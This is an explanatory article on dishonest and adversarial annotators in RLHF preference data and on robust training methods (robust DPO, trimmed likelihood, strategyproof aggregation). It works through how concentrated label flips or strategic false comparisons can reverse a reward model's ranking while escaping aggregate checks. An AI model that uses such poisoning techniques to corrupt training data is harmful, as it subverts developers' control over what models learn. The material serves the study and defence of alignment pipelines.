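# Strategic and Adversarial Annotation in Preference Data, and the Gap Between Proxy and True Objectives

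## How preference labels become a training objective

Preference data consists of people's choices between answers that an AI system gave to the same prompt. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, use this data to teach a model which answers people want, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF relies on annotators, who may be contractors who compare answers, users who click thumbs up or down under a reply, or members of the public who vote for one of two chatbots.

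Annotators do not always report what they think. Some misreport because they want the model to favor their own preferences, some because they are paid the same for careless answers as for careful ones, and some because they want to do harm. The developer extracts a proxy objective from the labels and trains the model on it. Misreported labels can move this proxy away from the true objective, which is what the developer wanted the labels to measure. The distance between the two is the proxy-objective gap.

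Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that RLHF, training on AI judges' verdicts, and training on automatic checks such as unit tests all optimise an imperfect proxy for human intent. In RLHF, that proxy depends directly on the honesty of annotators.

### From one choice to a trained model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why her bread did not rise. Answer A gives the likely causes in order; answer B is longer, more confident and partly wrong. An annotator picks A. The resulting preference label records the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one, but not why the annotator chose A or how strong the preference was.

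Developers often collect several comparisons each time an annotator reads a prompt. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text, annotators chose the best of four answers, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over several answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise labels, so one dishonest ranking can put many bad labels into the data, although the training formula averages over them so that each prompt counts once.

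To turn choices into numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every answer a score r and sets the probability that an annotator prefers A to B at

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

If two answers have equal scores, each has an even chance of being chosen. If A scores 1 point higher than B, it is chosen about 73% of the time, and if it scores 3 points higher, about 95%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change them, and the developer has to pick a zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that answers written by their annotators averaged 0.

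The scores come from a reward model, typically a copy of the language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number. The developer fits it by maximum likelihood, adjusting the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If 100 annotators judge the bread answers and 73 pick A, the best fit is r(A) − r(B) = ln(73/27), or about 1. Now suppose 20 of the 100 report B regardless of what they think. The other 80 split roughly 58 to 22, so the tally becomes 58 to 42 and the fitted difference drops to about 0.3. With 40 such annotators, the tally is 44 to 56 and B gets the higher score. Real datasets seldom hold 100 labels for one pair, but the network combines evidence from similar prompts and answers, and the fitting gives false reports the same weight as honest ones.

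The last step trains the language model itself, which in this role has the name of policy: a rule that assigns probabilities to possible answers. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developer subtracts a penalty for straying from the starting model:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy in training and π_ref its starting point. The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting ones, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

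This objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If the chatbot could give only answers A and B, and each was equally likely at the start, it would give A after training with probability σ((r(A) − r(B))/β). With honest labels, that is 73% at β = 1, the same as the annotators' own split, and over 99.9% at β = 0.1. When the penalty is weak, dishonest labels have little effect unless they change which answer has the higher reward. At β = 0.1, the 20 dishonest annotators still leave A with about 96%, but 40 would reduce it to about 8%.

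Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same solution without a separate reward model. They rearrange the formula for the best policy so that it expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends on the prompt alone.

In the Bradley-Terry model, the prompt term cancels because both answers share it. This leaves a loss on the policy's own probabilities, which the developer can minimise directly on the preference labels without sampling new answers during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the penalty is still implicit in the comparison with the reference model. The proxy also remains, as an implicit reward in the policy. In each update, a label receives more weight the more strongly the current scores contradict it, so a dishonest label has more influence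 on an obvious pair than on a close one. The same is true when fitting a separate reward model, which uses the same logistic loss.

### Two measures of the gap

The gap between the proxy and true objectives depends on how the true objective is defined, and papers define it differently. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a single hidden reward function that generates the honest choices. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses the average welfare of all annotators, assuming they represent the wider population. Under that standard, the true preferences of an annotator who lies count as much as anyone else's. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators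 and researchers, rather than human values in general.

Let V(π) be the average true reward of a policy, V̂(π) its average score under the proxy, π* the best policy by the true objective and π̂ the policy that training produced. Papers then use the word "gap" for two quantities:

- True-value loss is V(π*) − V(π̂): how much worse the trained policy is than the best one. Mandal and colleagues and Kleine Buening and colleagues both measure this, under the name of suboptimality.
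- Score excess is V̂(π̂) − V(π̂): how far the proxy overrates the trained policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, track this one, with a large "gold" reward model in the place of human judgement so that they can compute the true value cheaply.

The working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) includes both a "value gap" and a "reward score divergence". Sign conventions also vary. Wang and colleagues define the gap for a single answer as true reward minus proxy reward, while *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) subtracts in the opposite order.

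The two quantities can diverge completely. In one example, there are three possible answers, equally likely at the start, and two proxies from two sets of labels. All scores average 0 over the starting policy, and training picks the answer with the highest proxy score.

| Answer | True reward | Score, proxy 1 | Score, proxy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | −5 | −1 | −9 |

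Under proxy 1, the policy gives B. The proxy scores B correctly, so the score excess is 0, but the true-value loss is 3 because the labels ranked A, the better answer, too low. Under proxy 2, the policy gives A, the best choice, so the loss is 0, but the score excess is 4.

If the trained policy has the highest proxy score of any policy, its true-value loss is at most the score excess (how much the proxy overrates the trained policy) plus V(π*) − V̂(π*) (how much the proxy underrates the best policy). Labels can increase either term, so a developer who looks only for inflated scores will miss annotators who underrate good answers.

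Unlike true-value loss, score excess also depends on the scale of the proxy. Preference labels don't fix the zero point of the scores, so Gao and colleagues recentred every reward model to give the starting policy an average score of 0. They also had to correct the spread of the scores, because their gold model always labelled the higher-scoring answer as preferred, even when the two were nearly tied, and a proxy trained on such labels is miscalibrated.

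### Honest noise and three kinds of dishonesty

Annotators who honestly report their own judgement may still disagree with each other. For InstructGPT, the annotators who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model allows for such disagreement and uses the split in annotators' choices between two responses to estimate the difference in their scores.

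Noise at this level also makes deliberate mislabeling hard to detect. If an annotator reversed one label in ten, his agreement with an honest colleague would fall from about 73% to 68%, a drop too small to distinguish reliably from chance with 100 shared comparisons.

Dishonest annotators differ in what they want. Strategic annotators misreport their preferences to bring about a particular outcome from training. Kleine Buening and colleagues model them as drawing labels from false reward functions, chosen so that the final policy serves their real ones. They would report honestly if that served them better. Low-effort annotators want to be paid for less work and do not care how the model turns out. Adversarial annotators want to damage or subvert the model. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) see the growing practice of outsourcing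 annotation as their means of access.

Strategic, low-effort and adversarial annotators might all record that B beat A in the bread example. The strategic annotator might choose B because it recommends the brand of yeast he sells, the low-effort annotator because it is longer and looks thorough, and the adversarial annotator because it is wrong. A single label does not reveal the motive, but the remedy depends on it. A different training rule may change what a strategic annotator reports, and different pay or closer checking may change how a low-effort annotator works. An adversarial annotator may respond to neither, so work on such annotators tends to assume a limit on the number of labels they control. Mandal and colleagues assume an attacker can inspect the whole dataset and rewrite up to a fraction ε of it, including both answers and choices, and they use the same ε to represent noisy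 human judgement. Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish their work from this research because theirs concerns incentives. They use tools from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules under which self-interested people have reason to tell the truth.

### A measure with someone working against it

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing on British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this happens. In the regressional form, selecting for a high score also selects for the error in the score. In the extremal form, selection reaches regions where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. In the causal form, the regulator's intervention breaks the link between measure and goal. The adversarial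 form requires a second agent whose goals differ from the regulator's.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the adversarial form into two cases. In the first, the agent has its own goals and exploits the regulator's choice of measure. Their simplest model writes the measure as the goal plus an error term, M = G + X. The agent ties its aim to X, so when the regulator selects for high M, the regulator also unknowingly selects for what the agent wants. Strategic and adversarial annotators belong here. In the second case, the regulator creates the problem with an incentive. The standard example, which is historically doubtful, is a colonial bounty on dead cobras in India that led people to breed cobras. A developer who pays annotators per comparison, and gets comparisons made without reading the responses, is in much the same position.

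The fit is imperfect because Manheim and Garrabrant's agent responds to a measure the regulator has already chosen, whereas an annotator helps create the measure. The annotator can therefore influence the proxy while the developer builds it, and the policy can exploit the same proxy during training. Gao and colleagues reserve "adversarial Goodhart" for a policy that manipulates its reward model, but here the term refers to manipulation by the annotator.

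Accounts of dishonest annotators disagree on four questions. The first is who games the labels, which could be people with a stake in the model's answers, people trying to earn more per hour, or saboteurs. The second is how small a share of bad labels can do damage. In the bread example, 20% dishonest labels shrank A's lead and 40% reversed it, but the honest labels clearly favored A and the dishonest ones were all on a single pair.

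Collecting more labels averages out honest noise, but it doesn't remove the bias from dishonest annotators. If a fifth of annotators always report B, ten thousand labels yield the same fitted difference of 0.3 as a hundred do, only with greater precision. Optimising a measure fitted to such labels may not serve the true goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that optimising a flawed measure harder can be useless for the true goal or harmful to it, depending on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. Whether dishonest annotators produce errors that large depends on which of them are labelling the data.

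## Corruption as a bounded share of bad labels

A developer often cannot tell which annotators are dishonest or why. Robust statistics, the study of how to draw reliable conclusions from partly false data, does not require this knowledge. The analyst assumes only that the contamination rate, the share of bad labels, is at most ε, and looks for an estimator whose error stays small whenever ε is small. If this guarantee holds against an attacker who has read the whole dataset and rewrites the records where changes do the most damage, it also holds against a contractor who clicks at random and a seller who votes for his own brand, as long as together they supply no more than a fraction ε of the labels.

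Assuming a bounded share of bad labels has practical appeal, because a developer can count labels and limit how many each person supplies. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. If 40 contractors share the work equally, one dishonest contractor controls 2.5% of the data. A small share should also do limited harm, because there is a bound on how far one label can move a fitted model. For a simple form of DPO, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves that the number of labels an attacker must flip grows at least in proportion to the desired shift in the training gradient. But the harm also depends on which comparisons are mislabeled.

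### Random and concentrated flips

Suppose honest annotators prefer answer A to answer B by a margin of 2 on the Bradley-Terry scale, so that a share p = σ(2) = 0.881 of them choose A. If someone reverses each label with probability ε, the recorded share for A becomes

p̃ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

At ε = 0.1 this is 0.805, and the fitted margin is ln(0.805/0.195), or 1.42. A loses part of its lead but still ranks first. Random flips have the same effect on any pair when ε is below one half, because p̃ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

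Now suppose the same number of flips all fall on one kind of question, which makes up 15% of the comparisons. Ten of every 15 labels on those questions are then reversed, or two thirds. The recorded share for A there is ⅓ × 0.881 + ⅔ × 0.119 = 0.373, and the fitted margin is −0.52, so B now outranks A on those questions. The other 85% of the data is unchanged. The developer would not see the reversal in the overall tally, because A's share is 0.805, exactly as with random flips.

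If a share ε of the data has flipped labels, all within a slice of share s, then ε/s of that slice's labels are flipped, and its ranking reverses once s is below 2ε. An attacker who can see the labels does better by flipping only those that favor A. With a margin of 2, the attacker must flip just over 38% of a slice's labels, so a 10% budget can reverse the ranking on up to 26% of the data. Reversing it everywhere would require flipping 38% of all labels.

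### Correcting for random flips at a known rate

A developer who knows ε can undo random flips on average, since solving the formula above for p gives (p̃ − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which turns 0.805 back into 0.881. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, build this correction into the DPO loss. If L(A over B) is the ordinary loss for a label that records A as the winner, their robust loss for the same label is

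[(1 − ε) · L(A over B) − ε · L(B over A)] / (1 − 2ε).

This loss is unbiased because its average over possible flips equals the ordinary loss on the honest label. Write a for that ordinary loss and b for the loss on the reversed label. With probability 1 − ε the label survives and contributes [(1 − ε)a − εb]/(1 − 2ε). With probability ε someone has flipped it, and it contributes [(1 − ε)b − εa]/(1 − 2ε). In the weighted average, the b terms cancel and the coefficient of a is [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε), which equals 1. At a margin of 2 and ε = 0.1, the clean loss is 0.127. A surviving label contributes −0.123 and a flipped one 2.377, and their average with weights 0.9 and 0.1 is also 0.127.

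The drawback of the robust loss is its variance, which for a single label is ε(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε)² times the squared margin. This factor is 0.14 at ε = 0.1, 6 at 0.4 and about 25 at 0.45, and it grows without limit as ε approaches one half, where a label carries no information. Dropping the division by 1 − 2ε keeps the variance bounded and leaves the best policy the same, but it also shrinks the difference in loss between good and bad policies. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as DPO on clean data. That is 1.6 times as many at 10% flips, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. With enough labels, the true-value loss still falls to zero.

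Some increase in error from corruption seems unavoidable. *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a system uses rankings, a share ε of them corrupted, to learn how a user weighs several objectives. The error of any estimator grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε), and when ε is very close to one half, the error stops shrinking as rankings accumulate.

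Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method by having GPT-2 Large, a small language model, continue the openings of IMDb film reviews. The true objective was the score from a sentiment classifier, which is near 1 for positive reviews. They kept only pairs with a clear difference and flipped 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 training steps, robust DPO scored 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels, while DPO on the flipped labels scored 0.88. Conservative DPO, an earlier remedy, scored 0.83. Conservative DPO adds the loss for the reversed label where robust DPO subtracts it, so it further shrinks margins that the flips have already shrunk. In the example above, it would reduce the fitted margin from 1.42 to 1.07.

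The 0.88 for uncorrected DPO fits the arithmetic, because even when 40% of labels are flipped at random, most still favor the right answer. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also found that its predicted scaling trend persisted, with a slightly looser fit, when Bradley-Terry randomness made 33.6% of 300,000 labels differ from their noiseless versions. The noise in both experiments was random by design.

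When the flips are concentrated, the correction makes the results worse. The table shows the results of applying it with ε = 0.1 to the two datasets from the example, each with exactly 10% flipped labels.

| Labels | Recorded share for A | Ordinary fitted margin | Margin after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips, all comparisons | 0.805 | 1.42 | 2.00 |
| Concentrated flips, the attacked 15% | 0.373 | −0.52 | −0.66 |
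| Concentrated flips, the other 85% | 0.881 | 2.00 | 3.71 |

The correction strengthens the false ranking on the attacked slice and nearly doubles an already correct margin on the honest labels. A developer who knows the exact contamination rate can therefore still do harm by assuming that the flips are random.

### Finding bad labels when the rate is unknown

Another approach is to let the fitting procedure work out which labels look wrong. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give every label i its own offset δ_i, so that the probability of the recorded choice is

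σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + δ_i).

A large offset lets the model fit a strange label without changing its scores. To keep the model from fitting every label this way, the developer adds a penalty λ|δ_i| to the loss, which keeps most offsets at zero. When λ = 0.5, a label gets an offset only if the model scores the rejected answer higher, and the offset exactly cancels the difference. Without offsets, a label that contradicts a score difference of 3 has a weight of 0.95 in the update. With them, no label's weight can exceed λ, here 0.5, so the labels that contradict the model most strongly lose their usual extra influence.

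Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error of the learned rewards is at most a constant times s/n, plus a term that shrinks with more data, where s is the number of bad labels and n the total. This bound approaches zero only if s grows more slowly than n. If a fixed share of annotators is dishonest, s/n stays the same however many labels the developer buys. For the theorem, they also set λ so high that every offset is zero, which reduces the method to ordinary maximum likelihood. The theorem therefore bounds the error when bad labels are rare, but only experiments support the claim that the offsets reduce it.

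Those experiments used simulated robots, for which the true reward is known. In the harshest test, Bukharin and colleagues reversed the labels on the clearest comparisons, where one movement was far better than the other. On HalfCheetah, a running task, with 6.25% of the labels reversed, ordinary fitting achieved 94% of the return from training on the true reward, and the offsets achieved 90%. At the highest setting, which works out to about 25% reversed, ordinary fitting achieved 9% and the offsets 21%, so both methods failed with three quarters of the labels still correct. With ordinary human-like noise at its highest setting, the offsets raised the result on the same task from 79% to 89%.

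Bukharin and colleagues also applied the method to two real datasets without adding errors. It gave offsets to 1.2% of the labels in Anthropic's dialogue dataset and 10.8% of those in a dataset of Reddit summaries. Claude 3, a language model they used as a judge, agreed with the offset labels less often than with the rest, and models trained with the offsets beat ordinary DPO on both tasks. But an offset marks a label to which the model assigns low probability, and honest annotators with unusual opinions also produce such labels.

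*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that a single label is weak evidence of whether it was reversed. Even if the developer knew the true margin, and honest and reversed labels were equally common, the best possible test of one label would be wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(|margin|)), which is 12% at a margin of 2 and 50% for a tie. If only 10% of labels are reversed, a label that goes against the majority at a margin of 2 has a 45% chance of being reversed, so it more likely comes from an honest dissenter. Finding every reversed label among n labels is possible when all margins exceed roughly ln n. For 10,000 labels that is 9.2, which means honest annotators would have to agree 9,999 times in 10,000.

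### Guarantees against an attacker who chooses the records

Developers cannot reliably find the bad labels, so Mandal and colleagues try to limit how much those labels can affect the final policy. Their dataset holds N records, each with two trajectories and a choice between them. A trajectory is a sequence of up to H states and actions; for a chatbot, it can be a single answer. The attacker may rewrite any εN of the records. Mandal and colleagues call this Huber contamination, although in the statistician Peter Huber's textbook model, records are corrupted at random. Here the attacker chooses them, so the model covers every concentrated attack that changes no more than εN records.

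Their method fits the reward model robustly, then uses it in an existing algorithm for corruption-robust offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from a fixed dataset that someone may have tampered with. The second step must also be robust because the attacker may have altered the trajectories as well as the choices between them.

Mandal and colleagues fit the reward model with trimmed maximum likelihood. The developer fits the scores, sets aside the share ε of labels that fit worst, refits on the rest, and repeats until the improvement is negligible. With 10,000 labels and ε = 0.01, each round leaves out 100. This tends to remove bad labels that flatly contradict the honest ones. Any that remain have limited influence on the estimate, because the method bounds the size of the features, the numbers that describe each trajectory.

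How far bad labels move the estimate depends on coverage. Mandal and colleagues measure uniform coverage with a number ξ, which is how much the compared trajectories differ in the direction where they differ least. Honest labels keep the reward model's estimate for a feature stable when many comparisons bear on that feature, but a few bad labels can set the estimate when almost none do. The error in the reward model is roughly proportional to ε/ξ, where ε is the share of bad labels. Under uniform coverage, Mandal and colleagues bound the true-value loss by a constant times ε^(1−o(1)). The o(1) term goes to zero as ε does, so for very small ε the bound is nearly proportional to ε.

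Uniform coverage is a strong assumption, and Mandal and colleagues also study two weaker ones. One, a low relative condition number, requires the data to cover only the directions that matter for the policy one hopes to match. The reward estimate may then be far off in other directions, so the algorithm keeps a confidence set of all reward models that fit the labels almost as well as the best one. It looks for a policy that does well even if the least favorable of these models is true, a strategy called pessimism.

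To search the set, the algorithm needs an estimate of how the best achievable value changes with the reward model. The existing robust algorithm returns only the value, with an error of order √ε, so Mandal and colleagues estimate the slope by perturbing the reward model at random and comparing values. Small perturbations magnify the error, while large ones average out changes in the slope. The best compromise gives their bound of order ε^(1/4), the square root of the original error.

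They improve the bound under another condition, a bounded generalized coverage ratio, which requires the data to represent the target policy's average features well. In their linear setting, the slope is the best policy's average feature vector, so they design a robust algorithm that returns this vector along with the policy. The algorithm needs no perturbations, and its bound is of order √ε. Neither of the weaker conditions implies the other.

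The exponents make a large difference, as the next table shows with all constants set to 1.

| Coverage condition | Bound, as a function of ε | At ε = 1% | At ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform coverage | ε^(1−o(1)) | 0.01 to 0.09 | 0.0001 to 0.002 |
| Bounded generalized coverage ratio | √ε | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Low relative condition number | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.1 |

For uniform coverage, the lower figure ignores the o(1) term, and the higher one uses the bound that Mandal and colleagues prove, ε · exp(√ln(1/ε)). The usual comparison of 0.01 with 0.32 at 1% contamination therefore makes uniform coverage look better than it is, because the proven bound is only slightly better than √ε at that level. Under the ε^(1/4) bound, removing 99 of every 100 bad labels reduces the upper bound on the loss only by a factor of about three.

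### What no method can do

These are upper bounds, so a better algorithm might improve on them. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) prove a limit on such improvement when learning from numerical rewards. In the worst case, every algorithm loses at least an amount proportional to dHε, where d is the number of features.

Their proof concentrates the corruption, as in the example of the 15% slice. If the data cover d separate cases, at least one of them holds no more than 1/d of the records. The attacker corrupts only records in that case, which raises the local contamination to dε. With 100 cases and ε = 0.01, he can rewrite every record of the rarest case, and the learner cannot distinguish the rewritten case from a genuine one with the same records. More data does not help, because the number of records he can corrupt grows in proportion.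 Preference labels are open to the same attack. If a dataset covers 50 kinds of question equally and honest margins are 2, an attacker who controls 1% of the labels can reverse the ranking on any one kind, since this takes only 0.76%.

This differs from standard problems in robust statistics, such as estimating an average, where good methods have errors that do not grow with the number of dimensions. According to Zhang and colleagues, the difference arises because the learner has to estimate a separate reward for each case from one shared pool of data, and the attacker needs to spoil only one of those estimates.

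They also prove that without full coverage the learner must know ε in advance. Suppose 1% of the records concern option 1 and all of them report success, while option 2 succeeds half the time. If the data are clean, option 1 always succeeds. If an attacker controls 1% of the records, he may have rewritten every record of option 1, which may in fact always fail. The dataset is identical in both cases. A learner that assumes the data are clean has to choose option 1, and in the corrupted case it loses half of the possible reward.

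A developer therefore has to get ε from somewhere other than the preference labels. Trimmed maximum likelihood requires it to set how many labels are left out. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the flip rate is known and suggest tuning it by cross-validation, which checks predictions against labels held out of training. Because the held-out labels come from the same annotators, a developer can use them to estimate a rate of random flips but not to detect a consistent lie about one kind of question. Trusted labels on that kind of question would expose the lie.

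### Labels scrambled for privacy

The developer knows the flip rate in one situation, when she sets it herself. A preference label can reveal an annotator's private opinions, so some schemes flip labels at random before the developer sees them. In randomised response, the standard scheme, the annotator's device reports the true label with probability e^t/(1 + e^t) and the opposite label otherwise, where a smaller t gives more privacy. Because the developer knows this probability, the correction for random flips applies exactly.

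*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) and *SquareχPO* (2025) study datasets that are both scrambled and corrupted. The order matters. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that honest annotators choose A 88.1% of the time, and an attacker replaces 5% of the labels with votes for B. If the attacker acts before the scrambling, the false votes are scrambled too, and A's share after correction is 83.7% at any level of privacy. If the attacker acts afterwards, the false votes are not scrambled, but the correction still magnifies them along with the honest signal. A's share is then 80.8% at t = 1. At t = 0.1, a very private setting, it falls to 36.1%, so corrupting 5% of the labels reverses the ranking even though the corrupted labels are not concentrated anywhere.

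A developer who wants both privacy and robustness should therefore make sure that nobody can alter labels after they have been scrambled. This is hard to enforce if each annotator's device does the scrambling, because a dishonest annotator can bypass the software and send any label.

### Assumptions behind the guarantees

Mandal and colleagues assume that rewards are a linear function of features the developer knows in advance, but a language model learns its features from data and combines them in nonlinear ways. One could treat the model's last layer as the features, as theoretical work on DPO often does, but the guarantee under uniform coverage would then tolerate very few bad labels. It requires ξ to be at least 5ε. If feature vectors have length at most 1 and each comparison is a single answer, ξ cannot exceed 4/d for d features, so ε can be at most 0.8/d. Llama-2 7B, which Bukharin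 and colleagues fine-tuned, has 4,096 features in its last layer, which limits ε to about one bad label in 5,000. A guarantee at 1% contamination is possible only with 80 features or fewer.

The weaker coverage conditions avoid this restriction, but their bounds also grow with d. Under a low relative condition number, one term of the bound is proportional to d√ε. With 4,096 features and ε = 0.01, that term is about 410 before any other constants. The worst possible policy in this setting loses only 128, so the bound doesn't rule out any policy.

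The algorithms also depend on linearity. Under the weaker conditions, both search over reward models, and the search works only because the best achievable value is a convex function of the reward parameters, so every step downhill leads towards the lowest point. Mandal and colleagues note that this fails for more general reward functions, which would need new proofs. They tested only in preliminary grid-world simulations and left language models to future work. Robust DPO has a similar limit. Its error vanishes with more data when the policy is linear in known features, but for neural networks, the theorem of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues leaves an error term that more data does not remove.

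The bounds describe the worst case and do not imply that a real reward model collapses at 1% contamination. Because a network shares what it learns between prompts, one trained on a million comparisons about honesty may resist a few hundred false ones about medicine. But this sharing can also spread the effect of false labels to questions that no attacker touched. Linear theory with fixed features cannot determine which effect is larger, so poisoning experiments are needed to measure what share of bad labels does damage in practice.

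The contamination model also assumes that honest annotators share one true reward function. An honest minority with different tastes therefore counts as corruption, and trimming may remove its labels first. The model further assumes that ε stays the same whatever the developer does with the labels, which is false when annotators lie only if the training rule rewards lying.

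## Annotators who misreport to steer the model

Strategic annotators may lie under one rule for combining labels and be honest under another, so the share of false labels depends on the rule the developer uses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) places mechanism design before the training of the reward model because the way a developer collects labels determines which preferences she sees and what she must give up to get truthful ones. The true objective here is the average welfare of all annotators, including those who lie.

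### Averages and medians

Suppose five annotators are deciding how cautious a chatbot should be about medical questions, on a scale from 0 (blunt) to 1 (very guarded). They want 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, and each is less satisfied the further the model ends up from their own figure. If the developer averages honest reports, she gets 0.46. But the fifth annotator can report 3.1, which raises the average to the 0.9 they want. The total distance between the model's setting and the annotators' preferences is then 2.2, compared with 0.96 under honest reports.

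Annotators still misreport when reports are limited to the range from 0 to 1. The fifth annotator reports 1, and the others have reason to adjust their reports in response. The reports settle when the three lowest annotators report 0 and the two highest report 1, and all five of these reports are false. The average is then 0.4, and no annotator can do better by changing only their own report.

If the developer takes the median instead, honest reports give 0.4. The fifth annotator gains nothing by reporting 3.1, because the median stays the same. He can move it only by reporting less than 0.4, which takes the model further from what he wants. The same reasoning applies to the others, so all five can report honestly. The same annotators give five false reports under bounded averaging and none under the median, yet the model ends up at 0.4 in both cases, so a high rate of false reports need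 not mean a bad model. But a developer who believed the reports made under averaging would think her annotators were split between two extremes.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

Preference labels record only which of two answers won, so an annotator cannot report a number such as 3.1. He can still influence the model by lying about comparisons that matter little to him. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what a reward model learns when labels depend on hidden context, which is anything that affects a label but that the model does not see, such as who gave it. The paper proves that fitting the Bradley-Terry model then ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how often voters prefer it to the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data, with comparisons drawn evenly from all pairs.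 At the best fit, each answer's predicted total of wins equals its total in the data, so the answer with the most wins gets the highest score.

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, A, C. To get the model to give B, the second group claims to prefer C to A and labels the other pairs honestly.

| | Honest labels | With the false labels |
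|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 60% | A wins 60% |
| A against C | A wins 100% | A wins 60% |
| B against C | B wins 100% | B wins 100% |
| Total for A | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Total for B | 1.4 | 1.4 |

With honest labels, the fitted score of A is about 0.4 higher than B's. With the false labels, it is about 0.3 lower, so training toward the highest score now favors B. Only 13% of the labels are false, and all the labels that compare A with B are true. A developer who checked those labels would find nothing wrong, even though the reward model contradicts them. Voting theorists have long known that voters can gain from this kind of lie under the Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that annotators in RLHF may have the same incentive.

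The Borda count also ignores how strongly people feel. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom are high-income students with no use for information about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of customers have high incomes, and including the information lowers their welfare by 1 unit each but raises everyone else's by 10. Average welfare is 1.2 higher with the information, but 80% of honest labels favor leaving it out, so training removes it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average welfare from comparisons like these. Honest labels can therefore leave a gap between the proxy and average welfare, and the people who lose most from that gap have the strongest reason to misreport.

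### Strategyproofness

Kleine Buening and colleagues call a training rule strategyproof if no annotator can expect a policy that scores higher on his true reward function by labelling according to a false one, whatever labels the others give. A weaker version, ε-strategyproofness, allows an expected gain of at most ε from misreporting (ε here is not a contamination rate). The annotator picks his false reward function in advance, and his labels then follow the Bradley-Terry model for that function. Under this definition, someone whose true reward for A is 1 higher than for the alternative misreports if he always chooses A, since under the model he would choose it 73% of the time.

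Kleine Buening and colleagues keep each annotator's labels separate and fit a reward function to each set, with reward modeled as a weighted sum of known features of an answer. Consistent choices imply a large difference in reward between answers, so separate labels carry information about how strongly each annotator feels, which pooled labels lose. Annotators can therefore exaggerate their preferences through the labels they give.

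In one of their examples, a developer must choose one answer for two annotators. The answers have two features, which we can call detail and readability. Annotator 1 values only detail, and annotator 2 values only readability. Answer A has half a unit of each, while answer B has three quarters of a unit of detail and no readability. With honest labels, A has a total reward of 1 and B has 0.75, so the developer chooses A and annotator 1 gets 0.5. If annotator 1 labels as though he disliked readability as much as he likes detail, the apparent totals become 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B. The developer then chooses B, which gives annotator 1 0.75 and annotator 2 nothing. With a slight change to annotator 2's preferences, the same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that maximises the reward of the worst-off annotator.

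### How one annotator can ruin the outcome

The loss can be much larger when an annotator exaggerates about a feature nobody values. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this for Pessimistic Social Welfare, an existing method that maximises a cautious estimate of the annotators' average reward. A version of their construction with eleven annotators shows how the loss arises.

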